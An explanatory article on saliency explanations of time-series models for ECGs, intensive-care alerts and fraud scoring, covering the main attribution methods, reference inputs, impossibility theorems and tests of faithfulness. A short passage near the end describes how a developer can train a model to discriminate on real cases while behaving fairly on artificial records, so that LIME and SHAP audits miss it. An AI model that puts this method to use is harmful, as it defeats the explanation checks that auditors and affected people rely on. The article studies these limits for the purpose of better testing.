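# What clinicians and financial analysts can and cannot verify from saliency explanations of time-series models

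## What does a saliency explanation of a time-series model show?

A time-series model takes a sequence of measurements over time, such as the voltage trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a patient's vital signs, or the payments on an account. It often outputs a single number, such as the probability of a heart condition or of fraud. A saliency explanation, also called an attribution, gives each input, or each input at each moment, a score for how much it contributed to that output. The common methods are post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure computes the scores after training and the model never uses them.

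An ECG classifier's explanation looks the most like a picture. A standard ECG records twelve simultaneous electrical views of the heart, called leads, for about ten seconds. The model might output a probability of left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, and the software colours the stretches of the trace with the highest saliency scores. A cardiologist, or an emergency doctor with less practice in reading ECGs, looks at the probability and the coloured trace and decides whether to accept the label, correct it or order an ultrasound of the heart.

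An intensive-care alert system estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and laboratory results such as lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. It updates the estimate about every hour and sends an alert when the risk passes a threshold. The nurse or doctor on duty typically sees the risk beside a short list of the measurements that raised it. They then decide whether to go to the bedside, order tests, start treatment or take no action, often with several other patients waiting.

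Banks score each payment against the recent history of the account. Payments with high scores go into a queue, where a fraud analyst has a few minutes to release the payment, block it or phone the customer. The explanation of a score is usually a ranked list of features such as "amount compared with this customer's average" or "payments in the last hour". These features summarise a stretch of time, so the list has no time axis. Most of the evidence from finance concerns such lists and may not apply to dense heatmaps.

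In all three settings, the input is a table $x$ with $N$ rows, one per measurement, and $T$ columns, one per moment, and $x_{i,t}$ is the value of measurement $i$ at time $t$. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) defines the explanation as a second table of the same shape that scores each input cell's relevance to one chosen output. A ten-second ECG with twelve leads and 500 samples a second fills 60,000 cells, and 40 measurements taken hourly over two days fill 1,920.

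### How the methods compute a score

Write $f(x)$ for the output under explanation and $\phi_{i,t}$ for the score of one cell. The simplest method takes the slope of the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, where the size of a weight shows how much its input matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

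$$\phi_{i,t}=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network yields the whole table. The score measures sensitivity, that is, how far the output would move if the cell moved a little. How much the cell's actual value added to the output is a separate matter, and gradient times input is a first attempt at it:

$$\phi_{i,t}=x_{i,t}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

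Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box* that gradient times input estimates how the output would change if the cell went to zero, assuming that the slope stays the same along the way. Often the slope changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher inputs. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give the input no credit, although the score would be 0 if the input were 0. This problem affects time-series models because recurrent networks, a common design for sequences, regulate their memory with gates whose slope is close to zero at very high or very low inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that such inputs can be highly significant.

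Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, needs a reference input $r$ (also called a baseline), a set of values that stand for "this input is absent". The procedure moves in a straight line from $r$ to the actual input, takes the slope at many points on the way, averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the distance that the cell has travelled:

$$\phi_{i,t}=(x_{i,t}-r_{i,t})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,d\alpha$$

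In the small case, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input gets its full credit of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the path are enough to estimate the average. The scores of all cells add up to $f(x)-f(r)$, the difference between this output and the output at the reference. This property is called completeness.

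Occlusion needs no slopes at all. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and monitored the classifier's output at each position. For an ECG the square becomes a window of time, and the score of a block of cells $p$ is the drop in output when a replacement value fills the block:

$$\phi_p=f(x)-f(x\ \text{with block}\ p\ \text{replaced})$$

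The method works on any model the user can run, including a vendor's product whose internals are hidden. However, it can miss evidence that appears more than once. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of ten heartbeats has an abnormal shape, and all ten do. Covering any single beat leaves the output at 1, so every beat scores zero.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this case. Put the inputs in a random order, reveal them one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when input $i$ appears, and average over all orders. In closed form, with $F$ the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known:

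$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Each of the ten beats now receives 0.1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version known as SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that give each input one additive score, only this formula meets three conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The number of subsets to evaluate doubles with each extra input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, estimate that exact computation is feasible only up to about 20 inputs, so software for time series samples the subsets, groups moments into windows, or does both.

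The proof does not specify $v(S)$ or what it means for an input to be "unknown". Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output given the known inputs, then simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. Vital signs are correlated, so filling in blood pressure without regard to the other readings produces patients who could not exist, for instance with a diastolic pressure above the systolic. Filling it in from the other readings keeps the patient plausible, but a measurement the model does not use can then receive credit because it is correlated with one that it uses. Statisticians disagree about which method is right, but the first more directly shows a reviewer what the model used.

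Two respectable methods can give different results for the same model and the same reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of its two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the reference to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

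LIME replaces the model, near one case, with a simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch random parts of the input off, run the model on each altered copy, weight the copies by their closeness to the original, and fit a short weighted sum $g$ to the results:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of parts left on, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weight and $\Omega$ is a penalty on long explanations. The weights in $g$ are the scores. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it well, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Lundberg and Lee later found the closeness weights under which this regression returns Shapley values.

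Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which pass small filters along the signal and build up layers of feature maps, each a record of how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last such layer. They average the slope of the output over all positions of a map $A^k$ to get a weight for that map, add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero. For a signal with only a time axis:

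$$a_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_t\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_t},\qquad L_t=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_k A^k_t\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions. The result is coarse. In the image networks of the original paper the map had 14 by 14 positions, which software then stretches over the picture. If the last layer of an ECG network had 50 positions for ten seconds, each would cover a fifth of a second, longer than the main spike of a normal heartbeat. Many ECG networks also merge the leads in their first layer, and Grad-CAM then has one value per moment and gives all twelve leads the same colour. The cut at zero removes evidence against the diagnosis.

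### The reference input decides the ranking

Take a risk score that is simple enough to do by hand:

$$\text{score}=0.02\times\text{heart rate}+0.5\times\text{lactate}$$

A patient has a heart rate of 120 beats a minute and a lactate of 4 millimoles per litre, so the score is 0.02 × 120 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.4. Against a reference input of zero, heart rate contributes more than lactate, 2.4 compared with 2.0. Against typical values of 80 and 1, lactate makes the larger contribution, because heart rate contributes 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 and lactate 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

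| Reference input | Heart rate contributes | Lactate contributes | Sum | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 | heart rate |
| 80 and 1 (typical values) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | lactate |
| 75 and 3.6 (this patient, same morning) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | heart rate |

Only the reference changes between rows; the model and the patient stay the same. The choice of method makes no difference here, because for a linear model, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with independent inputs all reduce to the weight times the input's difference from the reference, the formula that Lundberg and Lee give for linear SHAP. Each row is correct for its reference: the second compares this patient with an ordinary one, and the third with the same patient a few hours earlier. A doctor might want either comparison. The first row is hard to defend clinically, because a heart rate of zero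 means cardiac arrest, not a missing measurement.

Few readers of an alert would know which row they were looking at. Developers commonly rescale each measurement before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so zero in the rescaled units is the average. Gradient times input therefore ranks heart rate first if the model takes raw values and lactate first if it takes rescaled ones. The plain gradient doesn't use a reference input, but it depends on units. It gives heart rate a score of 0.02 and lactate 0.5, a ratio of 25, which drops to about 3 if the laboratory reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre.

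Attributions depend more strongly on the reference input when inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey use an output equal to the product of two inputs, both at 1. Integrated gradients credits each input with half of the output if the reference is (0, 0), but credits the second input with all of it if the reference is (1, 0). They conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions and that a study should publish the reference input along with the heatmap. It seems fair to expect the same disclosure for products used on a ward or in a fraud team.

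### Heatmap, ranked list and text

A heatmap shows the table of scores as colour over the signal and keeps the time axis, so a reader can see which beat or hour scored highest. But software often rescales the colours so that the strongest score in each picture gets the strongest colour, which makes a case where every score is tiny look as vivid as one where a single wave dominates. Heatmaps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM also leave out the sign of each score, so they do not use different colours for evidence for and against the diagnosis.

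A ranked list gives each measurement one number. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the list shows the doctor that sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against. For a time series, someone must first decide how to combine each measurement's scores over time. Suppose heart rate scores +0.6, −0.5 and +0.1 over three hours, and lactate scores +0.3 in one of them. Heart rate's scores sum to 0.2, so lactate ranks first. If the signs are ignored, heart rate totals 1.2 and ranks first instead. A heatmap of the same scores would show heart rate with the brightest cell.

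Text is the easiest form to read, but it represents the scores least directly. A template can turn the second row of the table above into "risk is high mainly because of raised lactate". That sentence is true of the row, but it omits the reference input and the 0.8 for heart rate. A language model can also write the text, as a generated explanation, but nothing ensures that its sentences reflect any computed score unless the developer builds in that connection.

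### Why time series are harder than photographs

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues could use a black image as a natural reference input, because the network's output for it is close to zero. An ECG segment has no equivalent. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) list what earlier methods substitute for a removed segment (a flat line, noise, or an artificial signal with the same mix of frequencies) and argue that this choice frequently dominates the explanation. If a flat line replaces one heartbeat, a cardiologist would see a pause in the rhythm, which is itself a clinical finding. The model's output may change because the beat is missing or because a pause has been added, and the occlusion score combines the two effects. *GRAIL* replaces the segment with a plausible generated wave. This is more sensible than a flat line, but the wave is still a reference input.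 By default, the replacement comes from healthy recordings, so each score measures a deviation from normal.

The evidence also extends over many samples. A cardiologist looks at named regions of the beat: the P wave, when the upper chambers activate; the QRS complex, when the main chambers activate; and the T wave, when the main chambers recover. Cardiologists judge hypertrophy chiefly from the voltage of the QRS complex. Menadjiev and colleagues show a beat in which two samples have the same voltage but different meanings because they lie in different regions. A cardiologist can hardly agree or disagree with a claim that sample 137 was important. An irregular rhythm is even harder to explain this way, because the evidence is the varying distance between beats, which no single stretch of the trace contains. *GRAIL* therefore scores whole regions, and scores the patient's age and sex on the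 same scale. This helps where a specialty has named regions, as cardiology does, but bank transactions have none.

Whether a measurement was taken can itself be informative. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient worries them, so the existence of a result can predict deterioration even without its value. Hospital models usually fill the hours between tests with the last result or an average, and some add an input that records whether a test took place. A heatmap of this data can therefore highlight an hour when nobody took a measurement. It can also highlight "lactate" because the model responded to the test having been done, and a doctor who sees a raised lactate beside the alert will naturally assume the value was the reason. Similarly, in account data, a long gap before a payment may matter more than anything about the payment.

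Finally, almost anyone can see whether the highlighted patch in a photograph of a dog lies on the dog. Ismail and colleagues note that people can't check multivariate time series by eye in this way, and they found that methods that do well on images often do poorly on such series. A cardiologist can compare a heatmap with their own trained reading of the trace, but even a specialist has no familiar picture to compare with a heatmap of 40 measurements over 48 hours.

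### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depended on, and plausibility is how well it matches what a domain expert expects to matter. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against treating the two as one. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to signals. It gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, which learns to produce convincing sentences that may not reflect how the model arrived at the prediction. A heatmap can also be plausible without being faithful. It may colour the QRS complex, where a cardiologist would look for hypertrophy, when the output depended on the patient's age. Conversely, a map that colours the quiet line between beats looks wrong, but if it is faithful, it has usefully exposed a fault in the model.

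Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes but the model's output does not. If a recording starts a fiftieth of a second later and the predicted probability stays the same, the colour should stay on the same wave. The formal definition in Sarpong and Commey instead requires that the change in the scores never exceed a fixed multiple of the change in the input, whether or not the output changes. An explanation can meet either definition without being faithful to the model. A program that coloured every patient's QRS complex without using the model would be stable, and most cardiologists would find its explanations plausible.

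## Which claims would a reviewer have to check, and which can be seen in the explanation?

Suppose an ECG model reports a high probability of a heart attack, and the software's heatmap colours the ST segment, the stretch of trace between the QRS complex and the T wave. Cardiologists measure how far this segment lies above or below the trace's resting level, because a shift can mean that part of the heart muscle is short of blood. A cardiologist who agrees with the heatmap may be accepting six conclusions at once, and each needs its own evidence.

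| Claim | What settles it | Does the clinician or analyst hold that evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The highlighted measurement is real and correctly recorded | The original recording, a repeat measurement, the account ledger | Usually, or can get it quickly |
| 2. It matters medically or financially | Knowledge of the disease or of fraud | Yes, if the highlighted item has a name |
| 3. The model's output depended on it | Runs of the model with the item altered | No, unless they can run the model |
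| 4. The model used it in the right way | The model's outputs over a range of values | They can judge the outputs but rarely see them |
| 5. The output is correct for this case | An independent test, or what happens later | Sometimes, and often too late |
| 6. The model behaves alike on other cases | Results on many cases, across sites and groups | No. The developer may, or the hospital or bank that uses the model |

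Specialists have the expertise to check the first two claims, neither of which is about the model. A misplaced electrode or a restless patient can shift the ST segment, and a nurse can repeat the recording within minutes. A fraud analyst can look up the payment. The explanation helps by showing them where to look.

The fifth claim doesn't concern the explanation either. A blood test for heart-muscle damage, or a phone call to the customer, gives evidence about the output regardless of the heatmap. Some outputs can be checked by eye. The *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* gives the example of segmentation, where the software outlines a structure in an image and a physician can see whether the outline fits. The guide asks for much more intelligibility when the output is a diagnosis or a prognosis. An intensive-care alert is even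 harder to check, because the predicted deterioration is hours away and treatment prompted by the alert may prevent it, so a patient staying well doesn't prove that the alarm was false.

The remaining claims, the third, fourth and sixth, are about the model. Checking dependence requires experiments on the model. Checking behaviour on other cases requires testing the model on those cases, because the ST segment may drive the output for this patient but have no effect on it for a patient with a pacemaker. The fourth claim is the easiest to mistake for one that can be seen in the explanation.

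### Why "where" does not give "how"

Let $x$ be the shift of the ST segment in millimetres, positive above the resting level and negative below it. One model computes its risk score as $2x$ and another as $x^2+1$. The patient on the ward has a shift of 1 mm.

| | Model $2x$ | Model $x^2+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $x=1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient at $x=1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input at $x=1$ | 2 | 2 |
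| Output at $x=-1$ | −2 | 2 |

For this patient, the two models give the same risk and, with either gradient method, the same explanation. They give different risks for the next patient, whose ST segment lies a millimetre below the resting level. Cardiologists take a shift in either direction seriously, but the first model would score this patient lower than someone with no shift. A reviewer who agreed that the ST segment was the right place to look would have had equal reason to accept either model.

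Integrated gradients with a reference input of 0 separates this pair, with scores of 2 and 1. This is little help to a reviewer who sees only one of the models, because they cannot infer from a score of 1 how the model behaves at $x=-1$. Integrated gradients also fails to separate $2x$ from a third model, $2x-x(x-1)^2$, at $x=1$. Everything a reviewer could see there is the same for both models, since the output, the gradient and the integrated-gradients score are all 2. At $x=-1$, however, the third model outputs 2, while $2x$ outputs −2.

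The evidence for the fourth claim is therefore a curve showing the model's output at each plausible ST shift, with the rest of the recording held fixed. A cardiologist could judge that curve without knowing any machine learning, but the usual explanation gives only one number taken from it.

### What the impossibility theorems establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that functions like these exist for any pair of behaviours that a reviewer might want to tell apart near a given input. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and the reference output (or the average output over a set of reference cases). It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score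 it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem treats the reviewer as a diagnostic test. The reviewer wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows as one input moves a distance of up to $\delta$ either way, for instance whether the output rises or falls, and has only the attribution scores for this one case to go on. Sensitivity and specificity have their usual meanings, except that each is the worst case over all models that fit the description. The result is

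$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves the same trade-off.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, some of the reference values must lie outside the range the reviewer is asking about. This is true for most patients when the reference is zero, and for nearly any training set used as the reference. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to match any chosen behaviour inside that range while being piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

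The proof works because the scores depend on the model's output at the reference, which may be far from the patient. Changing the model away from the patient can therefore give the score any value without changing the model's behaviour near the patient. In the ST segment example, with a reference of 0, suppose a model's output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 2.5 at $x=0.5$, then falls by 1 for each further millimetre. At $x=1$ the output is 2, so integrated gradients gives the ST shift a score of 2, the same as for the model $2x$, even though more elevation now lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it.

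So a positive score does not mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero score does not mean that the model ignores the input. People do draw these inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

The theorem concerns only what a reviewer may conclude without further knowledge of the model. It does not show that a particular SHAP list for a particular trained network is misleading, since training might favour well-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether training helps in this way, using five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test cases, and moved each input they tested by up to 10% of its range in either direction to see how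 the model's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both on whether raising an input would raise the output and on whether moving an input made the output vary more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than chance on the images. None of the eight datasets was a time series, so the experiments do not show how well the methods do on an ECG or an account history.

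Several cases fall outside the theorem. For a linear model, the scores do show how the model behaves. For a small enough change in an input, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it, although "small enough" may be smaller than any change a doctor cares about. The theorem also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM is not complete, but this isn't evidence in its favour.

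Running the model repeatedly also works. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether changing an input by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the model's slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ runs at random values, Bilodeau and colleagues show, the reviewer never raises a false alarm and detects a sensitive model with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

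Five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time when the slope is at most 1, the input changes by 5% and the output changes by 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. A reviewer won't check every cell of an ECG this way, but can manage one named quantity.

Grouping the inputs may also avoid the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result that requires only very simple functions and a single group of correlated inputs. It also contains a positive result for explanations that score whole groups. Neighbouring samples of an ECG are strongly correlated, so this impossibility result may be the more relevant one for heatmaps over a signal.

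### The case against explanations for individual patients

Two papers from 2021 turned worries of this kind into advice for medicine. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, object to explanations as grounds for trusting a single output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reconstructs the core of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

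1. A heatmap marks an area and leaves open what it was about the area that mattered to the model.
2. The clinician has to fill that gap.
3. People tend to fill it with whatever they would have looked for themselves.
4. A clinician's agreement with the heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the model used the right feature in this patient.

The first step is hard to dispute, because the colour on an ST segment could reflect the segment's height, its slope or electrical noise on top of it. The third is a claim about psychology, so checking it requires experiments with clinicians. An example by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, reprinted in *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023), supports the fourth. It shows a photograph of a dog with a heatmap for the label "Siberian husky", coloured over the snout and paw, and a nearly identical heatmap for "transverse flute". Anyone shown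 only the husky heatmap would have thought that the classifier was working well.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi argued that people over-trust machines when they expect the machine to do something they can't or to reduce a risk, as in emergency and intensive care. She thinks an explanation may add to that trust without adding accuracy. Doctors instead need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it learned from a different population. No single heatmap contains this information, which bears on the sixth claim. She and her co-authors think hospitals should base their confidence on thorough validation across diverse populations.

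In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations give users only "ersatz understanding". An opaque model makes the prediction, and a second algorithm produces a simpler approximation of that model. The approximation can't be perfect, or it would be no different from the model, so the reasons it gives are not necessarily the model's reasons. They also argue that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to account for. Explanations do little to help assign responsibility after an error, because they only approximate the function that made the decision and a device may chain several opaque components together. Users also build stories around explanations and grow overconfident. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should not require explanations for approval,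 since this could exclude accurate models that are hard to approximate. They want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials that show how a device performs in the hands of its users. For a network that detects arrhythmias from ECGs, one of their examples, they think accuracy matters more than understanding.

The opening premise, that explanations only approximate the model, is the weakest as a general claim. It describes LIME, which does fit a second model, but occlusion measures exactly how much the model's output drops when a flat line replaces the ST segment. Readers go wrong when they take that drop as an answer to another question, such as whether the model treats ST elevation and depression alike. The conclusion about individual patients still holds, but a stronger reason for it than imperfect approximation is that saliency explanations show where in the signal the model responds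 without showing how it uses that part.

### What the defenders answer

Holm replies to Babic and colleagues that an explanation needn't be fully faithful to be genuine, since the ideal gas law is false of every real gas and still explains how gases behave. The analogy is fair but limited. Physicists know where the gas law breaks down because they have tested it, and Holm accepts that explanations of models have yet to meet the standard of validated scientific models.

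Holm also argues that validation alone can't be enough when doctor and patient decide together. For example, a system with an excellent record might recommend removing both breasts of a cancer patient. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it prefers this treatment to the alternatives. The example makes a good case for wanting reasons, but it doesn't show that a saliency explanation supplies them. Holm claims only that one could in principle.

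Cinà and colleagues answer the interpretability gap more directly. They think that critics have generalised from images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. A health record consists of values with settled meanings. If systolic blood pressure tops the list, the clinician knows what the score refers to, and may also know that the pressure is a side effect of a drug they control, which is a reason to discount the alert. Their illustration is Pacmed Critical, a tool at Amsterdam University Medical Center that predicts adverse outcomes after discharge from intensive care and lists the measurements that raise or lower the risk. (Cinà worked for Pacmed, the company behind it.)

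This reply works for the second claim. On that claim, ranked lists of named measurements, including most of those that fraud analysts see, do better than heatmaps over an ECG, where a single voltage sample means as little on its own as a pixel does. The reply does not work for the fourth claim. In the two-model example, "ST shift" was a named quantity with an agreed unit, and the reviewer still could not tell the models apart. Cinà and colleagues limit their point to what the importance is attached to and do not address whether its size is sensible.

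Someone who believes that a heatmap highlights, say, an animal's tail could check this by asking whether all cases with similar heatmaps show a highlighted tail, and whether all animals with tails produce similar heatmaps. This check has been proposed as a concept, not yet as a working test. It also requires a collection of cases and access to the model, so a clinician with one patient could not carry it out.

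Explanations are easiest to defend when they serve people who see many cases. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between explanation and validation a false one. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation that shows a model to be clinically implausible can spare a hospital from testing it. Explanations can also suggest which patient characteristics to balance across the arms of a trial. In response to concerns about misuse, they note that many researchers misread p-values, and argue that this calls for training rather than abandoning significance testing.

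Critics largely agree that explanations can help people who audit or study a model. Ghassemi wants explanations used to audit and monitor systems, and Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may draw testable hypotheses from them. The impossibility theorems concern the scores for a single case, so they do not settle what an auditor could learn from scores pooled over many cases. An auditor can also rerun the model to test a suspicious pattern, which the doctor on duty usually cannot do. The main dispute is whether clinicians should also see the explanation for each patient. Cinà and colleagues think they should, partly because clinicians who notice and report something odd can catch faults that validation missed. How often clinicians do notice would have to be measured.

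Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users request the output on altered inputs, which would narrow the gap between the two roles. In the ST example, one extra run at $x=-1$ distinguishes $2x$ from $x^2+1$. With a tool that takes named measurements, the user might only have to type in another value. With a model that reads the raw trace, someone would first have to redraw the ST segment so that the result still looked like a real heartbeat.

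## How is an explanation tested against the model itself?

Only experiments on the model can determine whether the ST segment drove an output. Researchers mostly use four tests. They test faithfulness by removing or restoring the highest-scored inputs, scrambling the model's weights, or planting a signal in a known place. They test stability by changing the input slightly.

### Removing and restoring inputs

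Suppose a patient's risk score is 10 points higher than it would be with typical values for every measurement. Lactate accounts for 5 of those points, blood pressure for 3, heart rate for 2 and temperature for none, and the effects are additive. The explanation ranks lactate first, followed by heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, so it has heart rate and blood pressure in the wrong order. A deletion test replaces the measurements with their typical values one by one, in the explanation's order, and records how many of the 10 points remain after each replacement.

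| Measurements replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation's order | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over random orders | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Explanation's order reversed | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

A good ranking makes the score fall quickly. Averaged over the four steps, the explanation's curve lies 1.75 points below the random one. With the correct order, the gap would have been 2 points, so the mistake reduces it by only 0.25. A ranking can therefore do well on this test even if some items are in the wrong place.

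An insertion test starts from typical values and restores the patient's own, highest-scored first. The model's score should rise quickly. When effects add up, as here, the two tests give the same gap, but they can differ when evidence repeats. The model described earlier outputs 1 if at least one of ten heartbeats is abnormal. For a patient with ten abnormal beats, replacing them one by one with normal beats leaves the output at 1 until the last is replaced, while restoring any single beat raises the output to 1. The order makes no difference in either test, so no ranking can do better than random, even one from a perfectly faithful explanation.

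Some studies compare the explanation's order with its reverse. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use the degradation score

$$DS=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(P^{\text{least first}}_i-P^{\text{most first}}_i\big)$$

where $P_i$ is the predicted probability after $i$ replacements. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values favour the explanation. (The same calculation on the table above gives 3.5 points.)

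Averages of such scores can hide differences between diagnoses. Baer and colleagues had found this earlier in four datasets, using five attribution methods (*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, 2025). Removing the highlighted parts often changed the output much more for one predicted class than for the other, and the replacement strategies with the best average scores tended to show the largest differences. One likely reason is that "normal" often means a finding is absent, so replacing parts of a normal ECG with other normal signal will hardly change the output, whatever the heatmap highlighted.

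### When removal creates signals the model never saw

If a test replaces a patient's lactate with a typical value but leaves a collapsing blood pressure in place, the resulting record may be unlike any in the training data. Training did not constrain the model's output for such a record, so a fall in the output may reflect the record's strangeness rather than the importance of lactate. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that this effect alone can make an explanation appear faithful.

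Removing samples in random order only partly controls for this. An ECG heatmap usually highlights continuous stretches, so removing the top-scored samples leaves flat sections in the trace. Random removal scatters the same number of flat samples across the ten-second recording, which looks more like noise. Part of the difference between the two curves therefore comes from how each method distorts the trace.

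One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), masks the highest-scored inputs in all the data, trains a new model on what is left and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random masking. Because the new model is trained on masked records, they are no longer unlike its training data. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. However, it tests a different model from the one used on the ward. If heart rate and blood pressure carry the same information and the original model used only heart rate, the new model can use blood pressure instead without losing accuracy, and a faithful explanation would fail the test.

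The tester can also fill the gap with realistic generated values, as *GRAIL* does, but someone then has to validate the generator too.

Artificial inputs can also let a developer deliberately hide what a model does. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and SHAP, which both query the model on artificial records. A developer can train a model to discriminate against a group on real cases but not on records that look artificial, so the explanation doesn't show the discrimination. A removal test that uses the same kind of artificial record could miss it too. A bank that buys its models from outside therefore has reason to test them on real cases as well.

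### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers makes its outputs meaningless, so an explanation of those outputs should change substantially. An explanation that stays the same reflects only the input, like the program described earlier that colours every patient's QRS complex without using the model.

Some published methods fail the randomisation test. The best-known case in Sarpong and Commey's survey is guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier hardly changed the maps from a method called SplitLRP. The rank correlation between the maps before and after was close to 1.

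Two random networks can give similar explanations of the same input simply because the input has strong features of its own. A test that randomises a model's weights therefore needs a baseline for how much the explanation should change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised the weights of a weather model with five different seeds, then compared the trained model's explanation with those from the five randomised models, and those five with each other. In its hurricane example, the trained model's explanation was always less similar to the other five than they were to each other, so training had changed it beyond what the input alone would produce.

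The result also depends on how similarity is measured. If one map has scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and another has 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the highest and lowest cells have changed places. Yet the maps' cosine similarity, on which 1 means the same direction, is 0.99, because all the scores are positive and nearly equal. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar case from tests of medical-image models. After full randomisation, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, while the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. The map would therefore fail the test on cosine similarity but pass it on overlap.

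Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. It can detect an explanation that doesn't depend on the model, but an explanation that changes when the weights change may still highlight the wrong inputs. The same is true of a related test that uses a model trained on shuffled labels. The examples above come from images and weather, so they don't show that a method would also pass on an ECG or fraud model.

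### Planting a signal in a known place

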